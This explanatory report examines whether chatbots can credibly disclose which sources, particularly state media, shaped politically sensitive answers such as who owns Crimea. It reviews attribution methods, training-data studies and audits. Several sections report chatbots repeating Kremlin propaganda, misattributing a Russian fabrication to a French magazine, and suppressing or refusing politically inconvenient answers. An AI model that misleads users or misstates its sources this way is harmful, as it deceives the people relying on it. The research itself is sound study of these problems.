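# Can language models credibly tell users which sources shaped a politically sensitive answer?

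## What it means for a source to shape an answer

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week.

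Chatbots' answers draw partly on text from state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, funds or runs. Unlike a visitor to a newspaper's website, someone reading a chatbot's answer usually can't tell which publishers it draws on. A source-type disclosure would be a statement attached to the answer that names the kinds of publisher that shaped it, such as "state-controlled media" (outlets whose content the government also controls). Whether such a statement could be truthful depends on what "shaped" means, which is harder to define than it seems.

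Russia has controlled Crimea since annexing it in 2014, but Ukraine and much of the world reject the annexation. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that English-language Russian state media say Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media say Russia "annexed" it. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 answered "Russia" when asked in Russian whom Crimea belongs to, and "Ukraine" when asked in Ukrainian. Newer models' answers differ less starkly between languages. Chupilkin had three 2026 models rate twenty statements about the war, some of them about Crimea, in 112 languages, and scored the balance from −100 (full agreement with the Ukrainian side) to 100 (full agreement with the Russian side). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by 70 points in Ukrainian and only 45 in Russian. Chupilkin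 suspects that wartime propaganda in the training text is part of the reason, but did not trace the gap to any text.

### Four places an answer comes from

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, including news reports about Crimea, encyclopedia entries and hotel listings, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The knowledge retained in the weights is called parametric knowledge. For most commercial models the text is secret, but Olmo 3 is an open model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) report in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that its main stage used 4.05 terabytes of text, followed by 180 gigabytes of more carefully filtered text.

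Pretraining alone produces a "base model", which continues a text rather than answering a question. Later training by the developer turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, this began with 3 gigabytes of example dialogues, followed by 810 megabytes of paired answers from which the model learned which kind of answer people prefer. A further stage of reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and code, rewarded the model for answers of the desired kind. The dialogues and paired answers together are roughly a thousandth the size of the pretraining text, but they strongly influence whether an assistant answers "Ukraine", sets out two positions, or declines to answer.

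Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents, usually from the web, and add them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval can reverse an answer. In a case study on Crimea in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o-mini, a small model of that time, favoured Russia when it answered from its weights alone and Ukraine when it was given retrieved documents, most of which supported Ukraine.

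The prompt is the last place a source can shape an answer. It includes the user's question and usually a "system prompt", standing instructions from the developer that most users never see. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that its instructions on political even-handedness "can make a substantial difference". In the 2023 test, changing only the wording of the prompt changed GPT-4's answers. A prompt that invoked a UN peacekeeper produced "Ukraine" in both languages, and one that asked for demographic reasoning reversed the original answers, giving "Ukraine" in Russian and "Russia" in Ukrainian.

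*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) divides the sources that can shape an answer into training data, which sets the model's weights, and input context, which the model receives along with the question. The difference matters in practice because anyone running the system can delete a retrieved page and ask again in seconds, whereas deleting a document from the training data means training the model again.

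### The counterfactual test

A source shaped an answer if the answer would have been different without it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a definition for training data. Under this definition, a source shaped a model's answer if a second model, trained the same way on the same data minus that source, would answer the same question differently.

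The two models can be compared in two ways. Most technical work compares their loss, which measures how improbable the original answer is under each model. The other method compares their answers, and counts *s* as a contributor only if the second model's answer no longer supports the original claim. Worledge and colleagues illustrate this method with the diameter of the moon. If the original answer is "3,475 kilometers" and the second model answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, because the claim is the same in different units. If the second model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers", the source did contribute. Likewise, a source whose removal turns "Crimea is Ukrainian" into "Crimea is legally part of Ukraine" has affected only the wording, so it would not count under this method, though it might still count under the loss measure. The second method seems right for a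 disclosure about politics, although tone and emphasis can mislead a reader even when the claim stays the same.

Naming the sources that pass this test is contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution means naming sources that support an answer, whether or not they caused it. Support may mean that the source contains the same words or a paraphrase, or that the claim follows from it. Whether a source supports an answer doesn't depend on the model. A UN resolution on Ukraine's borders corroborates the answer "Ukraine" whichever chatbot gave it, even if no chatbot ever had access to the resolution. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. A thousand travel articles that never discuss sovereignty, but always list Crimea among Russian resorts, might push a model towards "Russia" while containing nothing that a reader would recognise as an argument. Wührl and colleagues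 make the same distinction and warn that similarity between an answer and a text does not show that the model relied on the text. They add a looser criterion, under which any text used in building or running the model should be mentioned. That criterion suits paying authors, but it would be close to useless as a disclosure here, since "state media were in the training data" would be equally true of an answer about cooking.

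The test needs two refinements to be reliable. Because of chance, a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and training twice on identical data produces two slightly different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) illustrates the problem with a small network trained repeatedly with one example missing. The spread of results looked almost the same whichever example was missing, and only the averages over very many runs revealed a difference. The test must therefore compare rates, such as how often each model answers "Russia" over many trials.

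Asking how a model would have answered without a source also requires specifying what would replace it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped one source for another. The researchers gave the same base model extra training on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and kept everything else the same. The Wikipedia version of Qwen3-8B was, like the original, more receptive to left-leaning users in debate, while the Grokipedia version was more receptive to right-leaning ones. This counterfactual test gave a clear result for a type of source, but it covered extra training after pretraining, not text scattered through the original pretraining data.

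### When no single document is needed

In the opinion piece *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky reports searching for pages that mention Crimea in C4, a public web dataset that Google compiled and many developers have trained on. By his count, it contains 34.1 million such pages in Ukrainian, Russian and English, and almost 900,000 of them give Crimean locations a Russian address, such as "Simferopol, Russian Federation". He attributes at most 5% of the pages with Russian addresses to state media and their proxies. The rest come from sources such as hotels, bank directories, university registers and weather forecasts.

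Removing any one of these pages would change nothing. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) gives a short proof of this for an idealised case. Suppose *m* documents carry the same fact and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it. If one is removed, the model still learns the fact from the other *m* − 1, so the removed document scores zero. Every document therefore scores zero, although removing all of them together would change the answer. Real training is messier, but it presents the same obstacle. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) notes that one missing example among billions is unlikely to alter a model measurably, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that random variation from retraining often obscures the effect of a single example.

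Removing whole groups of sources only partly solves the problem. Most practical uses of attribution are about groups, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out, and a source type is a group. But if all the state media were removed from Dobrovolsky's pages, some 42,000 of them, about 850,000 other pages would still give Crimea a Russian address. In the idealised model, state media as a whole would also score zero.

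Another way of counting, the Shapley value, avoids the zeros by averaging over every order in which the documents could be added. In each order, the first document that contains the fact gets all the credit. Each of the *m* documents is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/*m* of the credit on average, and state media's share would be just under 5%. Zero is the right score for whether the model would have answered differently without state media, and 5% is a fair score for how much of the text pointing this way came from state media. A disclosure that doesn't make clear which of these it reports will mislead some users.

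### Text that nobody published

Governments also influence what a model learns by censoring text. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained simple language models on two Chinese encyclopedias: Baidu Baike, which is censored, and the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but which the government regularly blocks. The two sets of models associated concepts such as democracy and freedom with very different adjectives. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by researchers who studied state media in training data, explains that when a country forbids its media to criticise the government, text in that country's language contains less criticism, and models trained on that text learn less of it.

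Suppose Russian-language outlets inside Russia could not call Crimea occupied. The articles that would have done so would not exist. The definition from Worledge and colleagues requires *s* to be in the training data, so there would be nothing to remove, and even a complete list of contributing sources would not show what censorship had kept out.

One can also reverse the test and ask how the answer would change if the missing text were added, but nobody knows what that text would have said or how much of it there would have been. The uncensored encyclopedia is a reasonable substitute, but different people wrote it for different readers. (Adding state media to a model's training is easier because the text exists. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* and got more pro-government answers.) An honest disclosure about censorship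 would therefore have to describe a condition rather than name a publisher, for instance that much of the Russian-language text on the subject comes from a country that restricts its press.

### The developer's own training

A gap in a model's training data can produce the same kind of answer as a restriction imposed by its developer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models. One China-made model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The answer alone does not show whether the model was trained on too little text about Liu or had learned to avoid the subject. Pan and Xu reasoned that if gaps in Chinese-language text were the main cause, refusals should depend mostly on the language of the question, but they depended more on where the developer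 was. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and GPT-4o never did. This pattern fits China's rules, which require companies to restrict political content, though Pan and Xu say their comparison doesn't prove the cause.

Users can occasionally see the intervention happen. In *Russia's war in Ukraine*, a report for Euronews, Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, in English whether the Bucha massacre had been staged. Alice began with a correct answer, then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond. That replacement did not come from an article or broadcaster.

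Researchers disagree about how much of a model's politics comes from later training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with their finished versions by asking which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in invented incidents. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was near neutral on China as a base model and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 after later training. In six of the seven pairs, the model's view of China moved in the direction expected from the developer's home country. With only seven pairs, that could be luck, and Bladon and Bent concede that base models may hold preferences their questions missed.

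There is also good evidence that training text shapes models' political answers. Ceron and colleagues found that models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly (0.88) with those in their training text, and that most base models already showed these positions. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based, which is hard to explain by any one company's choices.

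Both can be true, as a study of American politics suggests. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that follows pretraining. Given the opening words "Medicare for All would", the base model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the finished model described the policy neutrally. But Tam could still find the direction inside the finished model that separates Republican from Democratic text, and earlier work had shown that amplifying this direction brings partisan writing back. On this account, the positions come from pretraining, and later training determines how much of them appears in the answer.

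A finished model might answer the Crimea question with "Russia controls it, most countries recognise it as Ukrainian, and the matter is contested". The facts come from pretraining or retrieval. The balanced tone probably comes from the developer. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to treat political viewpoints "with equal depth". Whether balance is fair in a given case is itself a political question, and Nilsson-Julien reports a test in which Western chatbots sometimes lent weight to Russian narratives through "false balance". A disclosure that listed only publishers could be accurate in every entry and still omit the developer's influence on the tone.

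### What a credible disclosure needs

A disclosure deserves belief if it meets four conditions.

"State media shaped this answer" is a contributive claim, which means it says that state media helped cause the answer. Finding a state-media article that matches the answer does not establish that.

It must also include everything important. Worledge and colleagues call the technical version of this requirement "recall", meaning the share of all qualifying sources that a method finds. Recall is not enough in the Crimea example, because the hotel listings, the censored press and the developer's training may each matter more than any outlet on the list.

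A statement about which sources shaped an answer is credible only if someone other than the developer can check it. A company with a reputation or a market to protect has reasons to slant such a statement, and a government may give it more reasons to do so. At present, outside checking is mostly impossible for training data because, as Wührl and colleagues note, commercial services do not disclose it.

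Finally, users have to understand what they are told about the sources. Wührl and colleagues doubt that non-experts could use the output of causal methods, which can point to texts with no visible connection to the answer. A user who reads "state-controlled media: 5%" also needs to know what the percentage measures.

There are four main ways to produce a disclosure. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if a training document had counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. Text matching searches the training data for passages that resemble the answer. Citations point the reader to web pages that the answer may or may not have been based on. In self-attribution, the model generates an account of which supplied information the answer depended on.

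## What counts as state media and how it reaches answers

Whichever method produces a list of sources, someone has to decide which of them are state media. Several of the studies below take this classification from State Media Monitor, a database that the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank, updates every year. *A Typology* (Dragomir, 2022) sets out the database's three criteria: who funds an outlet, who owns and governs it, and who controls its editorial line.

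Combining the criteria gives seven levels. At the first three (State Controlled, Captured Public and Captured Private), the authorities control what the outlet publishes. Outlets at the other four have editorial independence but differ in the state's role in funding and management: Independent State Funded and Managed, Independent State Funded, Independent State Managed, and Independent Public. Partisanship alone doesn't make an outlet "captured"; Dragomir requires "persistent, systemic control of editorial coverage" by bodies linked to the state. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *State Media Matrix* uses this many levels because a simple division into propaganda channels and independent public broadcasters leaves out the variants in between.

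### Outlets that are hard to place

The BBC is state media in the broad sense, because the British government sets the compulsory licence fee that pays for most of it. But the government doesn't decide what the BBC broadcasts. Li and colleagues, who use State Media Monitor's levels, count all 6.35 million British pages in their English-language data as independent.

Twitter ignored this distinction in April 2023, when it labelled NPR, the American public radio network, "US state-affiliated media". That put NPR in the same category as Russia's RT and China's Xinhua. NPR is a private non-profit and said less than 1% of its budget came directly from the federal government. Until then, Twitter's own policy had named NPR as an example of an outlet that receives state money but keeps its editorial independence. Within days Twitter changed the label to "government-funded media", and NPR stopped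 posting there. Twitter dropped its state-media labels later that month.

Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government funds, is rated State Controlled, the same level as Xinhua. Al Jazeera says it is editorially independent. One difficulty is that the level applies to the whole organisation, so a report on Qatar's ruling family gets the same level as a report on fighting in Crimea, although Qatar has much more reason to interfere with the first.

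An outlet's level can also change. Voice of America's parent body, the U.S. Agency for Global Media, counted as independent until State Media Monitor reclassified it as controlled in 2025. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 levels to every year, so a Voice of America article from 2014 counts as controlled in their data. The United States has 15.7 million English-language state-media pages, more than any other country, and the reclassification moved about 9 million of them from "independent" to "controlled".

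A list of outlets works worst for commercial newspapers that print government copy, as Chinese newspapers do under orders. Waight and colleagues worked with 530,694 articles from party and commercial papers that researchers had traced to scripts written by the central government. A list might class such a commercial paper as Captured Private or leave it out. Either way, it doesn't separate the scripted articles from any football report in the same issue that no official has touched.

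Outlets also repeat wording from state media without being ordered to. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* (Schlessinger and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often one outlet uses a quotation because another has used it. Its example of an outlet that may be independent but still shares its topics and sources with state media is Radio Echo Moscow. When the station ran a quotation after Russian state media had, it did so because of state media an estimated 24.7% of the time.

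Even a correct level can mislead if the country is missing. Li and colleagues compare Russian and Ukrainian outlets on Crimea, all of them state-controlled. "State-controlled media shaped this answer" could therefore refer to either government's media, and a user would probably guess Russia's.

### How much of it is in training data

Li and colleagues used State Media Monitor's list to search FineWeb, an open collection of web text for training language models. They built WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. Under the 2025 levels, the share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Under the 2022 levels, the share for the same pages rose from 33% to 82%.

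The 93% is also a share of a very small total, since state media of all kinds made up 0.36% of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets rose modestly, from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. So the mix changed mostly because public broadcasters nearly disappeared from the data, and only to a small extent because propaganda increased.

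Li and colleagues identify a likely cause for each of the two jumps in the series. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. In late 2024 many publishers began to block web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for such datasets, and pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets fell much less. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a similar imbalance among newspapers. Leading papers in democracies usually have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state outlets from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China are free to read.

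State media's share of all web pages may understate its importance for political questions, since most web pages have nothing to do with politics. Li and colleagues concede that its share of news pages would be a more appropriate measure, but they did not calculate it. On Crimea, they found 215,984 English-language articles from Russian-controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles supplied 95% to 99% of the factual statements on most Crimea topics.

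State media are also much more prominent in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. A high share isn't in itself a sign of propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the share is 7.7%, all of it from independent broadcasters.

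### Six studies of state influence

The 0.2% for Chinese covers only pages on the state outlets' own websites. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight and colleagues identified state media text by its wording instead of its web address. They combined the scripted newspaper articles with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine, and called the combined set "state-coordinated media". They then searched CulturaX, another open training collection, for Chinese documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles.

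They found 3.1 million such documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. A disclosure system that sorted sources by web address would recognise only that 12% and might describe the rest as blogs, forums or company pages. A match means that one document probably copied from the other, or both from a third, but it does not show which came first.

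Waight and colleagues report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Wikipedia because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data and could have filtered this text out, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised it. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave GPT and Claude models the first half of each, and checked whether the model produced something very close to the second half. The models did so for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. They had probably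 seen the wording in training, but it could have come from any of its many copies.

The third study tested whether the text affects answers, which neither earlier result establishes. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model with very little Chinese in its training data, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave every version the same English-language training as an assistant and asked it questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text had no effect, its answers would be judged more favourable half the time. After pretraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave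 the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time.

The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. Comparing the three sets separates the effect of government scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese text or more Chinese news. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model without extra pretraining called it "an autocratic country". After pretraining on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that "China is a democratic country". After pretraining on 64,000 ordinary web documents instead, it still called China autocratic.

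The experiment probably exaggerates the size of the effect in commercial models. Text that comes later in training tends to affect a model more, and here the state text came last and in concentrated form, instead of being scattered through trillions of words. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

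In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues looked for signs of the same effect in commercial models. If state text in Chinese matters, a model's answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. They put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With a model as the judge, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

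These percentages measure how consistently the answers differ, not by how much. If every Chinese answer were warmer than its English counterpart by one adjective, a careful judge could pick the Chinese answer as the warmer one every time.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the local-language answers about its government were compared with the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the difference was small or slightly reversed. The pattern did not appear when questions in the same languages were about the United States or China, so these languages do not simply produce friendlier answers about every government.

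These models are now out of date, so the team repeated the work on newer ones. Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers in current models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models also complete the state-media phrases much more often than the older ones did, but they complete ordinary web phrases more often too, so the increase may mainly reflect better memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of the nine models Messing compared, in both English and Chinese.

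Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone and that each result could have a more innocent explanation. People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, even without government scripts. The cross-country result is a correlation, and countries with different levels of press freedom also differ in many other ways. They also admit that they could identify only part of what the Chinese state promotes and almost none of its indirect effects. Their argument rests on the combined findings: state media text is in the training data, commercial models have memorised some of it, training a small model on more of it shifts the model's answers, and commercial models' answers differ between languages as these findings would predict. This makes a good case that state control of the media affects answers in general, but it provides no way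 to tell whether it affected a particular answer, which a disclosure would have to do.

### When the model looks things up

State media can also reach an answer through retrieval. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asking a model to choose which country a territory belongs to. They asked the questions in English and in the claimants' languages, and gave the model articles from WorldStateMedia. In some runs, the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question in Russian came with articles from Russian outlets. In others, they came from the state media of all the claimants. The articles were either in English, mainly for foreign readers, or in the outlets' domestic languages.

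Answers diverged most between languages when the model read one country's English-language articles. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing how often answers in the controlling country's language agreed with Wikipedia and how often answers in the other claimants' languages did. For two of the four models, the relative difference was over 100%. The articles that governments publish for foreigners may be more one-sided, or models may be more easily swayed by English text. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

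Mixing all the claimants' state media made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it did not make them more accurate. State-media articles lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in only 2, and the mixed articles did worst. Wikipedia articles raised agreement in 7 of 8 set-ups, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia also supplied the reference answers.

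The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. Newer models may be better at discounting a partisan source, but Li and colleagues leave testing that to later work. The experiment also gave the models only state media to read. A chatbot that searches the open web also finds news agencies, encyclopedias and fact-checks, so the experiment shows what happens when state media dominate the search results but doesn't measure how often that happens.

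### Audits of chatbots in use

Several organisations have tried to measure how often they do. Most have looked at Russia's war in Ukraine, and their results are far apart.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. Later that year the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in several European languages and found Russian state-attributed content in 18% of the responses.

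In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that researchers had found chatbots citing material from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Reporters Without Borders investigation, names ChatGPT, Claude and Grok among the chatbots that let users in the EU reach and reproduce sanctioned content. These cases show that sanctions on a broadcaster do not keep its material out of chatbots, but not how often an ordinary user would come across it.

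NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more reassuring test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July and published in August. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). Six chatbots, all with web access, answered the 30 questions in English. They debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

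NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 responses (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The definition of failure was lenient for both. A results page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story, so a page with one sound article lower down passed. The 12 chatbot failures exclude answers that repeated the story but added a doubt near the end, which were counted as "muddled".

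The largest audit so far, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It put 6,000 automatically written questions to five leading models, about three times each, and collected nearly 90,000 responses. Some questions were based on Kremlin propaganda and others on ordinary news reports about Ukraine. Even when the questions came from Kremlin narratives, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When models did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited the Pravda network, but cited reliable news sources much more often.

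### Why the rates differ

Some of the fall from 33% to under 10% may be real, since the chatbots of 2026 are better than those of early 2025. But the audits also used different questions and counted different things.

An audit's results depend heavily on the topics it covers. In ISD's audit, as The Insider reports, chatbots cited Russian sources in 28.5% of answers about military conscription in Ukraine and perceptions of NATO, but in 10% or fewer of those about war crimes or refugees. With more questions about conscription, the overall figure would have been higher for the same chatbots.

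The wording of a question matters as much. ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often when ISD's question had a manipulative slant as when it was neutral. This may be because a chatbot turns the question into a web search, and a search containing the distinctive words of a false story tends to find pages that repeat it. If the story is new, there may be few other pages to find. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that no certified fact-checker had addressed.

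Suppose a chatbot cites Kremlin sources in 30% of its answers to slanted questions and 5% of its answers to ordinary ones. An audit with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 17.5%, while one in which a tenth of the questions were slanted would give 7.5%. Both figures would be correct, but readers would need to know the mix of questions to compare them. Google raised a similar objection to the NPR test, calling its questions "rare" and unrepresentative. That is a fair point about average users, but it is less persuasive as a defence because someone who has just seen a false story on social media is quite likely to ask why the supposed event happened.

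Audits also differ in what they count. Greene and Shapiro measured three things separately: whether an answer agreed with a Kremlin narrative, whether it gave the Kremlin's view without correction, and whether it cited a known propaganda outlet. A different company's model did best on each, so the ranking depends on which measure an audit uses. ChatGPT rarely agreed with the Kremlin's view, Claude almost always corrected it, and Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites.

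A chatbot can cite state media without endorsing it. It may link to RT to report what Russia claims, or to say that the claim is false. In NPR's test, ChatGPT answered a question about a petition against Taiwan's president by noting that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media". This is close to an unprompted disclosure of source type, but an audit that only counted references to state media would record it as a problem.

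An audit's result also depends on whether it counts answers or links. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's links go to Russian state media and each answer has ten links. If the links are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one such link is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The same behaviour could appear in one report as "18% of answers" and in another as "2% of sources".

Small samples also make these results harder to interpret. ISD found Russian sources in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for German and French, a difference that could easily be chance. The NPR test's 180 responses all concern the same 15 stories, so one awkward story could account for several of the 12 failures. Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, not explaining how they chose them, and neglecting random variation in models' answers. Their own audit is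 much stronger on all three counts and is the best available evidence on what someone asking about Ukraine is likely to see.

What counts as state media also depends on the list of outlets used. NPR identified state media in the chatbots' citations using State Media Monitor, a researcher's list of web domains based on it, and databases of Russia-linked sites from two companies and the French government. FDD audited citations of "state-aligned" media, its term for outlets that repeat a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. State Media Monitor lists Al Jazeera as state media, but an audit limited to Kremlin sites would not include it.

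A list of state media also doesn't help when a chatbot names the wrong source. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread the claim through a video impersonating the magazine. A disclosure based on Meta AI's answer would have attributed a Russian fabrication to a private French magazine.

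NPR found that chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude cited such sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in answers that succeeded. The sources may have misled the model, or the stories that were hardest to debunk may have had few other sources to cite. Telling these explanations apart would require removing the sources and asking again, which the test did not do.

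The low rates in these audits are compatible with Waight and colleagues' findings. Greene and Shapiro counted agreement with particular Kremlin narratives, whereas Waight and colleagues compared how favorably answers in two languages described a government. A chatbot could reject every false story about Ukraine in English and still describe the Chinese leadership more favorably in Chinese than in English. If that favorable description came from the model's training, the answer might contain no link to state media.

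## How influence functions trace an answer to training documents

Nobody can afford to run the counterfactual test on every training document, because each test requires retraining the model, which costs millions of dollars. Influence functions instead estimate the result from the finished model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks, the family of programs that includes language models.

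### The formula, step by step

Call the full list of a model's weights θ. For each training document z, the loss L(z, θ) measures how improbable the document is under those weights. Training on n documents is a search for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)] / n

Call the weights at this minimum θ₀.

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. At θ₀ the gradient of the average loss is zero, because otherwise some small change to the weights would lower the loss. The gradients of the individual documents are usually not zero there, but they add up to zero.

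The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each number in the gradient of J changes as each weight changes. It describes how sharply the average loss curves upwards around the minimum. Where the curve is steep, a small move away from θ₀ makes the model noticeably worse at predicting its training text, but where it is flat, the weights can move a long way before the predictions get much worse.

Now give one document, z, slightly more weight in training by adding ε × L(z, θ) to the average loss, where ε is a small number. The minimum moves from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. At the new minimum the gradient of the new total must again be zero. For a small shift, the gradient of J there is approximately HΔ, since it was zero at θ₀ and the Hessian gives its rate of change. Writing g for the gradient of the document's own loss, this gives

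HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and therefore Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g

H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian H, turns the document's gradient into a shift in the weights. The shift is large in flat directions, where the other documents provide little of what Koh and Liang call "resistance", and small in steep ones.

The last step is to work out what the shift does to the answer. Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "Russia" when asked whom Crimea belongs to, and let a be the gradient of f. The change in f is approximately a · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. Each document starts with a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n:

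change in f after removing z ≈ (1/n) a · H⁻¹g

A document matters to an answer if training on it moves the model's weights in a direction that changes the answer, even if the document and the answer share no words.

### An example with ten documents

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is also its output. It trains on ten documents about a government. Four are favourable, with a value of 1, and six are not, with a value of 0. If the loss on a document with value x is ½(θ − x)², the total loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the ten values, so the trained model outputs 0.4.

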